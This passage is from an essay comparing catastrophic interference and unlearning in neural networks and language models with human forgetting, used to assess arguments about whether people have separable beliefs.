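The overlap formula helps to explain the collapse. Questions about people's hometowns all have much the same form, so they produce similar keys, and each training step on a new person affects the old answers too. In a simplified model, Palit and colleagues give all the keys a common part of strength *α*. Each old fact's hidden state *h* then moves at approximately the rate

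d*h*/d*t* = −*α* *δ̄*

where *δ̄* is the average error gradient of the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to any particular old fact, so all the old hidden states move together.

Suppose the model's scores for one person's hometown are 5 for Boston, 3 for Chicago and 1 for Paris, and all the new people come from Europe. If training raises the score of every European city by 6, the model will answer "Paris", with a score of 7. But Boston still scores higher than Chicago, so the model has kept the information that this person comes from Boston. In the simplified model, even when accuracy on A was at its lowest, most of A's facts still had the right answer ranked first among the answers on A's list.

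The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales every hidden state to the same length. Because the length is fixed, a large common shift shrinks whatever distinguishes one fact from another. This does no harm while the model has learned only which list the new answers are on. Once it starts to learn the answers individually, the shift interferes, and further training reduces it. The slow decline comes instead from small changes to individual facts that add up. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the trained model's outputs, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained.

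Another test used OLMo 2, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights, and real facts it already knew. When the model learned arbitrary facts about invented people, its old answers collapsed and recovered in the same way. When it learned which companies make certain products, its old answers did not recover. A product's name often hints at the kind of company that makes it, so the common shift may have stayed useful. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change in each table of weights restored most of the old answers, while removing a random direction had no effect. This is only one model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways, but the result is good evidence that much of the early damage was to the model's access to its facts.

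### Removing chosen facts

Unlearning is the closest thing in engineering to Henry's nap, because its aim is to make a model forget chosen information, such as private data, and keep the rest. In the experiments on interference, by contrast, the forgetting is accidental.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, describes two families of methods. The first changes the model's weights. Its simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step so that the right answer becomes less likely. Others train the model to say that it doesn't know. The second family leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model runs, for example by altering its activations. These methods preserve the model's general abilities, but they may only suppress the answer.

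The standard test is a benchmark that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, built from 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. The procedure is as follows:

1. The experimenter trains a language model on all 4,000 questions and answers.
2. The experimenter applies an unlearning method to 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors, which means 2, 10 or 20 people.
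3. A score called forget quality measures how closely the result resembles a model that trained only on the other authors.
4. A second score, model utility, measures how well the model still answers questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world in general.

The comparison in the third step is possible only because the authors are invented, so the experimenter can be sure that a model has never heard of them. The comparison also provides a standard for forgetting, which was missing in the case of Henry's nap. A model that has lost only these facts should behave like one that never learned them.

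Maini and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried unlearned effectively. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports that methods based on gradient ascent badly damaged model utility, and that a different training objective avoided most of the damage. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1 for removing two authors. When 10 or 20 authors had to be removed, models trained with the older methods it tested mostly produced nonsense about them. This does not resemble ignorance closely, because a model never trained on text about an author would produce a fluent guess.

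Both scores are based on the model's outputs, so a model that still stored the facts but never revealed them could score as well as one that had lost them. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested four unlearning methods on image classifiers. Accuracy on the removed category fell to zero or very near it, yet probes could still identify the category 70 to 83 per cent of the time. Some of the probes' success could come from what the classifiers had learned about other categories, as the control by Hess and colleagues showed.

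*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines a fact as removed if the weights after unlearning, *U*(*θ*), carry no information about the true answer, *Y*. This is written *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, where *I* is mutual information. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has lost this fact, its weights should be the same, apart from chance, as if the year had been 1949.

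Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger looked for signs of hidden facts. They had a model unlearn the years of many twentieth-century events, retrained it on four-fifths of those events, and tested it on the rest. Knowing when one event happened is little help in guessing the year of another. They then calculated

Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

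For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with all three methods tested, as long as unlearning had not done much damage elsewhere. Most of these facts had evidently remained in the model after unlearning.

The result was different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had recently taught the model. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent. The questions were multiple choice, and a model never trained on the birthdays reached at most 31 per cent accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100 per cent, the unlearned models did little better than this one. The birthdays may have been erased, although Deeb and Roger point out that their test can't prove it, since a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model. Facts from a short period of extra training may also be easier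 to remove than facts from pretraining.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the birthdays in the model by training only the first half of its layers to learn them and only the second half to unlearn some of them. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent for the chosen people and stayed at 82 per cent for the others, so the model could stop giving particular people's birthdays while still storing them and giving most of the rest. After retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays, its accuracy on the other suppressed birthdays reached 83 per cent.

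### Storage, access and belief

Spurious forgetting weakens the case that shared weights make facts inseparable. If a model that answers only 11 per cent of the old questions still has 96 per cent of the old facts in its weights, storing the new facts did little harm to the old ones. The early arithmetic networks may have lost more, since they relearned the old sums only modestly faster than they learned new ones.

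Unlearning provides evidence on the other side. When a model relearns the years of some events and the years of others come back too, the unlearning method must have changed something those facts all depended on, rather than removing them one at a time. Someone who lost a hundred beliefs at once, and recovered them all when reminded of a few, would not be much like Henry. But this shows only how certain methods work. The results for the invented birthdays suggest that other facts can be erased, though Deeb and Roger removed them as a set, and nobody has shown that a method could erase just one.

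Whether a hidden fact is still a belief depends on what a belief is. If a standing belief is a stored representation, the model in Zheng and colleagues' experiment kept nearly all its beliefs but could no longer use them. If a belief is a disposition to answer and act in certain ways, the answer depends on whether the disposition is blocked or absent. A suppressed belief is much like the solubility of a sugar cube in a plastic wrapper, which is still soluble though it can't dissolve until it is unwrapped. A fact that comes back only after further training is more like the hardness of unfired clay, which isn't hard yet, though firing would make it so. On this dispositional account, the model lost most of its beliefs about the people it had learned about earlier within 150 steps, and lost them together, even though the information was still there.

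## How people forget

Psychologists were studying how new learning disturbs old memories long before anyone trained a neural network. Their evidence concerns behaviour, meaning which answers people can still give after they have learned something else. It doesn't reveal how the brain stores those answers, but the test of independent change doesn't depend on that. (The theory of complementary learning systems is one explanation of this behaviour.)

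### Eight syllables and sixteen adjectives

McCloskey and Cohen took their standard for human forgetting from Barnes and Underwood's *"Fate" of First-List Associations in Transfer Theory* (1959). Participants learned an adjective for each of eight nonsense syllables until they got the whole list right once. Different groups then spent one, five, ten or twenty trials learning new adjectives for the same syllables. According to Delprato's *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall* (1968), participants finally saw the syllables again and had four minutes to write down both adjectives for each.

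Recall of the adjectives in the first list declined gradually as groups had more practice on the second. McLaren reports that when people got more than 90 per cent of the second list right, they could still recall about half of the first. Control groups suggest that the passing of time doesn't explain the loss.

This task became the standard test for networks partly because it is easy to copy. It is also hard for people, since every syllable gets a second answer that competes with the first. If a network still forgets far more than people do, the difference can't be explained by the human task being too easy.

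The experiment also lets us compare people with the network at the same stage of new learning, not just after the same number of trials. McCloskey and Cohen's network had lost practically all of the first list before it got any of the second list right, whereas people had lost only half of the first list by the time they had nearly mastered the second.

But people don't reliably meet the definition of independent change either. The second list gives nobody a reason to doubt the first, yet people who learned its eight pairs lost about four of the old ones. So with material like this, people don't usually learn without collateral change, though they sometimes do. Someone who knows 90 per cent of the new adjectives and 50 per cent of the old ones must know both adjectives for at least 40 per cent of the syllables, which is about three of the eight.

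### Lost or only out of reach

Participants failed to write down half the old adjectives, but they may still have had them in memory. In the 1930s John McGeoch argued that learning a second list doesn't weaken memory of the first. On his account, both answers remain at full strength, but people asked for the old one sometimes think of the new one first. If he was right, people in these experiments don't lose any beliefs.

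In 1940 Melton and Irwin found evidence that competition doesn't fully explain forgetting. If it did, people should forget most when they most often give a second-list answer by mistake. But with more practice on the second list, these mistakes became more common and then much rarer, without a matching fall in forgetting. Melton and Irwin concluded that forgetting had another cause, which they called Factor X, and suggested that people were unlearning the old answers.

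Barnes and Underwood's test asked for both adjectives and allowed plenty of time, so that the two did not have to compete. Recall of the first list still fell, which led many psychologists to accept that unlearning was real. But that conclusion depends on four minutes being enough to recall whatever remains in memory, and Delprato's own experiment casts some doubt on that.

His participants learned one list of eight pairs and then had fourteen trials on another. Some of them next spent about seven minutes repeatedly trying to recall the first list, without feedback, while others spent that time on an unrelated task. On the written test that followed, the repeated attempts had improved recall of the first list, but the time alone had made no difference. The attempts did not help people who had learned only one list. So at least some of the adjectives people could not recall right after the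 second list were still in memory, and something about the second list had made them hard to retrieve.

When two answers conflict, people also seem to lose some of the pairings themselves. Delprato also describes an experiment that McGovern published in 1964, in which people who had learned two lists received all the syllables and adjectives from the first and had to match them up. This helps anyone who remembers a pairing but can't bring the adjective to mind. McGovern predicted that people would do worse at both matching and recall if the second list used the same syllables, but worse only at recall if it used new ones. With a few exceptions, that is what she found.

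Old answers may also come back with time. In a 1948 experiment, Underwood gave people a syllable and asked for an adjective from either list. Over 24 hours, the numbers of answers from the two lists drew closer together. He took this as a possible sign of spontaneous recovery, the return of an old response without further practice, which Pavlov had seen in dogs that began to salivate again after a rest. The evidence is weak, because the gap would also narrow if people forgot the second list faster. In 1995 Mark Wheeler reported a stronger result. People recalled more of the original material after a delay than right after the interfering lists.

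An ordinary trained network can't recover in either of these ways. For a person, trying to remember is a kind of practice, but a network's weights stay fixed between training sessions, so neither waiting nor asking it the same question a dozen times helps. The language models that Zheng and Palit studied recovered many of their old answers, but only with more training or when an experimenter altered the model.

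### Which memories suffer

People can lose access to old items without learning anything new. Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork showed this in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting* (1994). Their participants studied pairs made of a category and an example, such as "fruit–orange" and "fruit–banana", with six examples in each of eight categories. They then practised recalling half of the examples from half of the categories, with the first two letters as a hint. Twenty minutes later, they saw each category name and tried to recall every example they had studied:

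| Examples | Recalled |
|---|---|
| Practised | 74% |
| Not practised, from a practised category | 38% |
| From categories with no practice | 49% |

Practising "orange" made people less likely to recall "banana" than if they had practised no fruit. Recall was 11 percentage points lower, a drop of a little under a quarter. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting. Part of the drop could come from the test, since people tend to write down the practised fruits first and may then have trouble thinking of others. But the effect also appears when the experimenter asks for each example separately and supplies its first letter.

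This is collateral change, because recalling one fruit is no evidence against another. It is much milder than catastrophic interference but resembles it. In the 1994 experiments, recall fell most for the examples that came most readily to mind for a category. Similarly, when training favours one answer in a network that chooses among competing answers, the scores of the more probable rivals fall most.

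People also forget something very specific here. They still know that a banana is a fruit, but they have lost, or can't retrieve, the fact that "banana" was on a list they studied half an hour ago.

In McGovern's experiment, learning a second list of adjectives made it harder for people to recall the first, even when the two lists shared no syllables. She explained this by treating the setting of the experiment as a cue. People start to associate the room and the task with the new adjectives, which makes the old ones harder to produce.

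Postman, Keppel and Stark (1965) found that people unlearned much less when the answers in the two lists were of different kinds, such as letters in one and adjectives in the other. By contrast, the recall of old answers by Palit and colleagues' language model collapsed when all the new answers came from a different list. This is probably because a person who has to recall an adjective can ignore all the letters at once, whereas the model's shift towards the new answers carried over to old questions.

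In other cases, people can't get rid of a belief even when they have good reason to. The readers who kept blaming paint and gas for the warehouse fire after a correction showed what psychologists call the continued influence effect. The effect is weaker if the correction supplies another explanation, such as signs of arson. So it seems easier to replace a belief that explains something than to just remove it.

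This doesn't quite count against the common-sense view, because the example of Henry's nap requires only that a person can lose one belief, not that he can do so on request. But it does show that people often cannot delete a single item when asked, whereas the owner of a semantic network could.

### Sudden losses

Experiments on list learning might understate how severely people forget. In *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (Brashers-Krug, Shadmehr and Todorov, 1994), participants learned to control their movements under one kind of unfamiliar force and then another. They showed evidence of catastrophic interference with what they had learned first under some conditions, but seemed immune under others. Brashers-Krug and colleagues took this to mean that motor learning can consolidate, or become more resistant to disturbance after it is first acquired. They reproduced the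 pattern in a modular network in which some connections changed quickly and others slowly.

Rats may be another case. Experimenters can train a rat to press a lever for food that arrives a fixed time after each trial begins. The rat presses fastest around when it expects the food, so its pressing shows how long it expects to wait. In one experiment, rats learned a wait of 40 seconds, then one of 8 seconds, and then went back to 40. They adjusted no faster to the second change than to the first. This looks like a complete absence of savings, as though learning the 8-second wait had erased everything they had learned about the 40-second one.

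Other rats learned both waits together, with food coming sometimes after 8 seconds and sometimes after 40. When the experimenters later switched from one wait to the other and back, these rats adapted quickly. A network that has alternated between two lists would probably also adapt quickly when switched from one to the other.

The rat result is suggestive, but it compares a first change from a long wait to a short one with a second change from short to long. If rats are naturally slower to lengthen an expected wait than to shorten it, their earlier training may have helped them relearn the 40-second wait without this comparison showing it. A better comparison would be with rats that learned the 8-second wait first and had never experienced the 40-second one.

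The rats also should have stopped expecting food at 40 seconds once it started to arrive after 8, so losing that expectation was not collateral change. Surprisingly, having learned the 40-second delay once did not make it easier to learn again.

It's not obvious that we can learn much about belief from either case. A skill isn't true or false, and people can have one without being able to say what they know. Patients with amnesia like HM's can learn new skills but can't retain new facts, so the two probably depend on different parts of the brain. Sudden loss of a skill shows that living nervous systems can forget this way, but it gives little reason to expect that Henry would lose his beliefs about his kitchen the same way. The rat's expectation is closer to a belief, because it's about the world and can be wrong. But a rat has one expectation about when the food will come, and revising it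 is very different from adding one fact to thousands of others.

### People and networks on the same tasks

All of these comparisons are between human and network results from different experiments. More recently, researchers have given people and networks the same tasks in the same order.

In an experiment that Timo Flesch and others published in 2018, people decided whether to accept or reject pictures of trees for a north garden or a south garden. The trees varied in how leafy and how branchy they were, and only one of these features mattered in each garden. Some participants learned the gardens one after the other, in blocks, while others switched between them at random. A network would normally need the mixed schedule. But *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) reports that people who had trained in blocks did better on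 a later test that mixed the two gardens, and were less influenced by the feature that didn't matter.

The 2018 work also included networks. A helpful starting assumption about the task reduced their forgetting, but only people benefited from training in blocks, as *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control* (2022) points out. To reproduce the human pattern, Flesch and colleagues changed a network in two ways. They made the signal for the current garden sluggish, so some of it carried over to the next trial and frequent switching blurred the two gardens together. They also added a rule that strengthens connections between units active at the same time, which led each garden's signal to switch on its own set of hidden units. After training in blocks, the network used nearly perpendicular patterns for the two gardens and did not forget.

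People in this experiment always knew which garden they were in, so they had two clearly labelled rules to keep apart. That is very different from having thousands of unlabelled facts. In a newer experiment, nobody told the learners that the rule might change.

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught 305 people where six imaginary plants grow on a ring-shaped map. Each plant had one location in summer and another in winter, and the angle from the first to the second was the same for all six, for instance 120 degrees clockwise. After 120 trials, six new plants appeared without announcement. The angle stayed the same for one group, changed by 30 degrees for another, and changed by 180 for a third. After another 120 trials, the original plants came back. Participants saw the correct summer locations but got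 no feedback about winter, so their winter answers showed which angle they were using. The researchers also trained a matching network for each person on the same trials in the same order.

After a 30-degree change, the networks applied the new angle to the old plants, losing the old rule entirely. After a 180-degree change, they kept the old rule, because they had learned the new one in directions at right angles to it. People showed a weaker form of the same tendency. Their probability of using the new rule on old plants was about 0.2 higher after the small change than after the large one.

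That average combines two groups. After the 30-degree change, some people used the new rule on the old plants and others went back to the old rule, with few in between. Holton and colleagues call the first group lumpers and the second splitters. Lumpers made up 47.5 per cent of the 80 people analysed. The analysis left out another 21 who never learned the new rule, so lumpers were about 38 per cent of everyone given the 30-degree change.

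Neural networks showed a similar division, depending on the size of their starting weights. Networks with small starting weights train richly, while those with large ones train lazily, which means their hidden units' responses hardly change. After the 30-degree change, the rich networks always used the new rule on the old plants, while the lazy ones did so with a probability of 0.20. The other scores in the table run from 0, for an answer on the opposite side of the ring, to 1, for a perfect answer. Guessing would average 0.5.

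| | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in winter score when the new plants appeared | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Winter score for an old plant whose winter location they had never seen | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Summer score on the old plants during first training | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Splitters were better at remembering individual locations, and at the end they could also say more accurately whether a plant had first appeared early or late in the experiment (90 per cent correct, against 76 for lumpers). Lumpers were better at applying a rule to unfamiliar plants, so they were not simply careless, and their forgetting of the old rule seems to be connected with their ability to generalise. Holton and colleagues also tried networks with elastic weight consolidation, rehearsal and separate modules, but none matched the splitters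 as well as lazy training did.

The lumpers' mistake is weaker evidence against independent change than it sounds. A lumper who worked out all six winter locations from one rule had one belief about an angle, not six separate beliefs about winter, so when that belief changed, everything they inferred from it changed too. Nobody told participants that the rule applied only to particular plants, so they could reasonably have concluded that the whole planet now followed the new one. The mistake was also small, because using the wrong angle put each plant only 30 degrees from its true location.

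Even so, the experiment makes it hard to claim that people are protected from interference and networks are not. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, people and a network also both showed interference when two tasks were similar but not identical. Earlier, Mirman and Spivey (2001) had found that people suffered more interference after learning structured material than unstructured material. They argued that this required two memory systems with very different mechanisms, but *Differential retroactive interference in humans* offers an explanation with a single distributed network.

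Follow-up work from 2026 has not yet added human evidence. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) and *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) use the plant task to study networks with different structures, and both state that they do not treat the task as a model of human behaviour.

### From lists to ordinary beliefs

How much less people forget than networks do depends on the network and the material. With the same kind of list, people did far better than the networks of 1989. But the sparse memory model lost only 11 per cent of its score on other questions after learning a thousand facts, while people forgot half of a short list when they learned another. These two results aren't directly comparable, because the new trivia facts didn't share questions with the old ones. A figure for human forgetting therefore means little unless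 we know how closely the new items resemble the old.

People and networks differ more clearly in where the damage falls. In people, it mostly affects memories that share a cue, a category or a setting with the new material. Networks have produced much stranger mistakes, such as that oaks can swim or that human skin is vermilion, but psychologists have hardly looked for mistakes of this kind in people. Nobody asked Barnes and Underwood's participants whether they still knew their own addresses. They surely did, and people would notice if a vocabulary lesson made them forget something like that, but small losses among unrelated beliefs could easily go unnoticed.

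Lists of syllables are also a poor sample of what people believe. The syllables are arbitrary, and participants have known them for only a few minutes and will never need them again. Experimenters often choose the second list to conflict with the first. Henry's belief that refrigerators are cold is decades old, he uses it every day, and he could infer it again from dozens of other things he knows. Interference with beliefs like that is probably much rarer than these experiments suggest.

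But some everyday beliefs are like the syllables. A new password replaces an old one, and a driver parks in a different space each morning. Henry's belief about his keys is similar, because he has answered the question "Where are the keys?" hundreds of times, usually with a different place. If learning today's answer damages anything, it will most likely be his memory of where he left them yesterday.

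## Does interference show that there are no separate beliefs?

Someone who wanted to use catastrophic interference to show that there are no beliefs could argue as follows:

1. If people have beliefs as common sense conceives them, they can gain or lose one belief while every unconnected belief stays as it was.
2. A system that stores everything in shared weights can't gain or lose one item in that way, as catastrophic interference shows.
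3. People store whatever does the work of beliefs in shared weights.
4. Therefore, people have no beliefs as common sense conceives them.

Premise 1 comes from Ramsey and colleagues, who illustrate it with Henry's nap. They suppose Premise 3 without asserting it, so their conclusion is conditional on it. They argue for only part of Premise 2, that networks like A contain no distinct state for each proposition, and they base this on how many weights take part in each answer and on the comparison with Network B. They don't mention catastrophic interference or cite any research on it, although McCloskey and Cohen had published their experiments a year earlier. They come closest when they complain that Henry wouldn't need massive retraining to learn where his keys are, which they treat as an objection to the networks.

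Adding interference improves the argument in one respect. Premise 1 is about what happens to a single believer, and the interference experiments follow a single network as it learns, whereas networks A and B were trained separately.

### What a forgetting curve counts

McCloskey and Cohen showed that one way of training a network destroys what it had learned, but the "can't" in premise 2 requires that every way does. If premise 2 is about shared storage in general, it is false, because the right correction to the network with two weights adds one fact without disturbing the other.

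A defender of the argument from interference could restrict it to large networks and ordinary training, where the evidence is less clear. The sparse memory model learned many facts in a row while forgetting little, but ROME's edits spoiled most of GPT-2 XL's correct answers to other questions about the same subject. Nobody has shown that a large network, or a person, can gain one fact without anything else changing.

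The experiments behind premise 2 also contain some evidence against it. After one pass through the twos, McCloskey and Cohen's network still got about ten of the seventeen ones right. So a network can lose the disposition to answer one sum correctly while keeping the disposition to answer another correctly. Ramsey and colleagues call the dispositions of such a network "functionally inseparable", but forgetting curves show that some of them disappear before others.

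Dispositions can be lost one at a time without being independent. Ice on a pond may be able to hold a child, a woman and a horse, and as it thins it loses these three dispositions one by one, starting with the horse. But it can't lose the ability to hold the child and keep the ability to hold the horse, because all three depend on a single quantity, the strength of the ice. If a network's answers were like that, we could count them as they were lost, but we couldn't pick any one of them and remove it alone.

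Which of a network's answers are damaged depends on what it is being taught. When McClelland and colleagues taught their network that penguins can't fly, most of the damage was to answers that differed from the penguin's, such as "fly" for the robin. A lesson about a different exception would presumably have damaged different answers. Still, a list of the answers that survived overstates how well the network has kept its answers separate, because it leaves out shifts too small to reverse an answer.

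### Turning the argument around

Premises 1 to 3 and the claim that people have beliefs can't all be true, so a person's doubts about these four claims, measured as probabilities, must add up to at least 1. If someone is 99 per cent sure that people have beliefs, as common sense conceives them, their doubts about the three premises must total at least 0.99. They can then be no more than 67 per cent sure of at least one premise. The argument doesn't determine which of the four claims to doubt.

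An opponent of connectionism would reject premise 3 and reverse the argument. People can gain one belief at a time, and systems with shared weights can't, so people don't store their beliefs in shared weights. Ramsey and colleagues expected their conditional to be used this way by Fodor and Pylyshyn. The research on interference supports this version more than the original. When learning lists of adjectives, people forgot far less than the 1989 network did. The network's failure to match human memory on such a simple task is a poor reason to revise our view of human memory.

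However, the reversed argument counts against connectionist networks only when they combine shared weights with training on each new item alone. Someone who accepts the theory of complementary learning systems can keep premise 3 and attribute the interference to the training schedule.

In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (1994), a review of Andy Clark's book *Associative Engines*, Stephen Stich separates two claims that a modeller might make about a network. On the "modest" interpretation, the finished network does its task in something like the way people do, but the training is only a convenient way to set the weights. On the "developmentally realistic" interpretation, the training also resembles the way people learn. Stich doubts the second interpretation, partly because backpropagation is implausible as an account of either psychology or the brain.

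He doesn't apply the distinction to interference, but it creates a problem for anyone who does. Catastrophic interference happens during training. On the modest interpretation, training has nothing to do with human learning, so interference is no evidence about how people gain and lose beliefs. On the developmentally realistic interpretation, it is evidence, but the model predicts that people will forget far more than they do. Either way, it is hard to infer from the 1989 experiments that people have no beliefs. A defender of that conclusion needs a model that forgets roughly as much as people do and still can't change one item at a time.

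Ramsey and colleagues would reply that they only defended a conditional, which is true if human memory doesn't work like their networks. That is correct in the logician's sense of a conditional, but "If human memory works like Network A, the Moon is made of cheese" would then be true too. Their conditional is more interesting only because the nature of the networks is supposed to make it true. Premise 2, or whatever else shows that the networks contain no beliefs, has to establish that connection, and the falsity of premise 3 does nothing to support it.

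### Which belief made Clouseau suspicious

Ramsey and colleagues rest their own case more on how beliefs act than on how they change, and their main example is Inspector Clouseau. The butler has told Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. According to common sense, he may have inferred this from either belief or from both, and there is usually a fact about which. Ramsey and colleagues argue that in a network like theirs it has no clear meaning to ask which belief led to the conclusion, because the network uses the same weights whatever it concludes.

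A system could pass the test of independent change and still be unable to draw a conclusion from just one of two relevant beliefs while it holds both. Suppose that an output unit stands for "the butler is lying" and switches on when its total input exceeds 0.5. What the system has stored about the hotel adds 0.6, and what it has stored about the train adds 0.7. An editor can reduce either contribution to zero without affecting the other. But while both are stored, both add to the total every time, so the system never reaches its conclusion from the information about the train alone.

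A detective built like this would always reason from all his relevant beliefs. That would be unusual, but if we asked which of two beliefs he inferred his conclusion from, "both" would be a definite answer. It would be too strict to say that he has no beliefs because he always uses all the relevant ones. The more serious objection to separate beliefs is that, for some networks, the question of which beliefs led to a conclusion has no answer.

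Clark thinks that a belief does have its own causal role, and that we can find that role without locating a separate part of the network. As Stich sets out the proposal in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. For example, a man who sees a car crash calls the emergency services. He would not have called if he hadn't believed there was a crash, but he would have called even if he hadn't believed that cats have fur, so the first belief was a cause and the second was not. Clark adds that to be a believer at all, the agent must grasp the concepts in the belief and have a conscious mental life.

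Clouseau is a counterexample. Suppose he suspected the butler because he believed that the train was out of service. Without that belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and suspected the butler anyway, but the belief about the train still caused his suspicion. Stich points out that such cases are common, because people often have several independent grounds for a conclusion.

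The objection is sound, but it isn't specific to networks. If two boys throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it, the first stone caused the break even though the second would have broken the window anyway. The Clouseau example does show that removing beliefs is not a reliable way to discover which of them led to a conclusion. If an experimenter could edit Clouseau's memory, he would still suspect the butler after losing either the belief about the train or the belief about the hotel, and would stop only after losing both. The results would be the same whether he had reasoned from the train, the hotel, or both. So even a perfect method for editing single facts would not show which beliefs he had reasoned from.

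Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), dispute an earlier step. They take the argument to assume that when the units and connections that store one item are active, every other item stored in them is active too. They offer a small network as a counterexample. Defenders of the original argument answer that the features that act separately in this network are not the distributed ones.

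The clerk who writes down only the sum and difference of two numbers illustrates Forster and Saidel's point. For 50 and 30, he writes 80 and 20. To recover the first number, he adds half of each entry, 40 and 10. Both entries also help to store the second number, so he uses everything that stores it. Yet the second number makes no difference to the answer. If it had been 10, the entries would have been 60 and 40, and half of each would still have added up to 50.

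In this example the record is distributed by any standard, since each entry depends on both numbers. A defender might still object that every *part* of the record played a role, and that only a way the parts can vary together played no role. That is true, but it matters only if a belief, as ordinary people understand it, has to be a part, and they seem to have no view about that.

However, the second number is idle because it is irrelevant to the question, while both of Clouseau's beliefs are relevant to the question he is trying to answer. For one of them to be idle, something other than relevance has to be different on the day. Network A has no such difference, because activation passes through it once, from input to output, and it never uses one stored proposition to work out another. It therefore contains no inferences of Clouseau's kind.

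A network that works in several steps could make it clearer which belief it used. Suppose that it feeds each output back in as part of the next input, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning before it answers. On Monday, someone mentions timetables, and the network produces "the morning train is out of service" and then "the butler is lying". On Tuesday, the conversation is about holidays, and the network reaches the same conclusion from its belief about the hotel. The weights store both facts together and are the same on both days, but the activations differ and show which of the two standing beliefs became occurrent.

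Ramsey and colleagues could say that only the occurrent state acts here, and that the standing belief is a disposition with no separate existence. But people ordinarily describe standing beliefs in much the same way. Stich himself supposes that the belief about the hotel might have been "recovered from long term memory and pressed into service". If a belief does nothing until it comes to mind, then to act separately, as the story requires, it only has to come to mind on one occasion and not on another.

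This account covers only the beliefs that come to mind. Clouseau's conclusion also depends on his belief that nobody can travel on a train that isn't running, though this probably didn't come to mind. It is unclear, in Clouseau as well as in a network, whether a background belief like this "played a role."

### Believers without inner parts

One can also resist the argument by denying that beliefs are stored at all. On dispositional accounts such as Eric Schwitzgebel's, believing that the keys are in the refrigerator consists in being disposed to look for them there, to say so when asked, to be surprised if they are missing, and so on. Daniel Dennett has a similar account. As Stich reports it, something is a believer, whatever it has inside it, if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in great detail by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If that is right, no discovery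 about weights could show that there are no believers.

In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark argues that to call someone a believer is to comment on the skills of the whole person, not to describe some component. Using sentences to report beliefs doesn't show that anything inside the person has the structure of a sentence, just as using sentences to describe geology and cooking doesn't show that rocks or soups do. Clark expects the inner workings to be fragmentary. Brain damage can remove one narrow ability and leave closely related ones intact, which suggests that what we think of as a single piece of knowledge, such as knowing a friend's face, depends on many specialised systems. He doesn't think this discredits everyday talk about knowledge. It may even explain why such talk is useful, since the talk picks out a pattern that nobody would notice by looking at the systems one by one.

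Dispositional accounts deal well with messy cases, such as the language model that could no longer answer questions about facts it still stored. On these accounts, a belief is a large cluster of dispositions, and training can remove some and leave others. A dispositionalist can list what the model would still do and what it wouldn't, and say that the word "believes" doesn't fit very well.

Dispositionalism runs into difficulty over what beliefs cause. According to Stich, Clark denies in *Associative Engines* that common sense has to treat beliefs and desires as "straightforwardly causally potent". But people say that Clouseau became suspicious *because* he believed the train wasn't running, and they mean something that could have been false even if he had believed it. A dispositionalist needs some other way to make sense of this, perhaps by appealing to how Clouseau's thoughts actually went,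 as in the network that reasons in steps.

The other familiar difficulty is that the account seems to count too many things as believers, including Egan's remote-controlled robots and any robot that looks up its response to every situation in a gigantic table. Clark excludes these robots by also requiring that a believer be able to judge that it misapplied a concept in the past, and that it sometimes have conscious experiences that involve the concept. Stich answers that his cat can't make such a judgment, yet several members of his family would insist that it has beliefs.

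Bogdan regards everyday psychology as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, not as an early theory of how minds work. On this view, eliminativism fails because there is no theory for science to overthrow. The hope that science will confirm beliefs as inner states fails for the same reason.

None of these philosophers had asked ordinary people what they think. Stich admits that he was as much at fault as Clark for making claims about ordinary people's views without testing them, and says that the question calls for experiments. He compares these with research on people's everyday ideas about physics, some of it by Michael McCloskey, who also named catastrophic interference. A simple experiment could test premise 1 by describing a woman who learns a phone number and loses fifty unrelated facts, then asking people whether she had ever believed those facts.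 Most would probably say yes.

### Tacit knowledge and thought logs

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have "tacit knowledge". She takes the notion from Martin Davies, who doubted that creatures with distributed storage could be thinkers. Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system has explicit knowledge if it consults a stored statement, such as a database entry. It conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever produces the behaviour. It has tacit knowledge only if a single mechanism inside it is responsible for all the behaviour that fits.

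Suppose two networks both answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, however someone phrases the question. One has memorised a separate answer for each phrasing. The other uses the same mechanism for every phrasing, which Davies calls a causal common factor. An experimenter can tell the networks apart by changing parts of each. A change to the common factor should alter the answers to all the phrasings, while a change to one memorised answer should leave the others as they were. The experimenter also has to check that answers to questions about other things stay the same.

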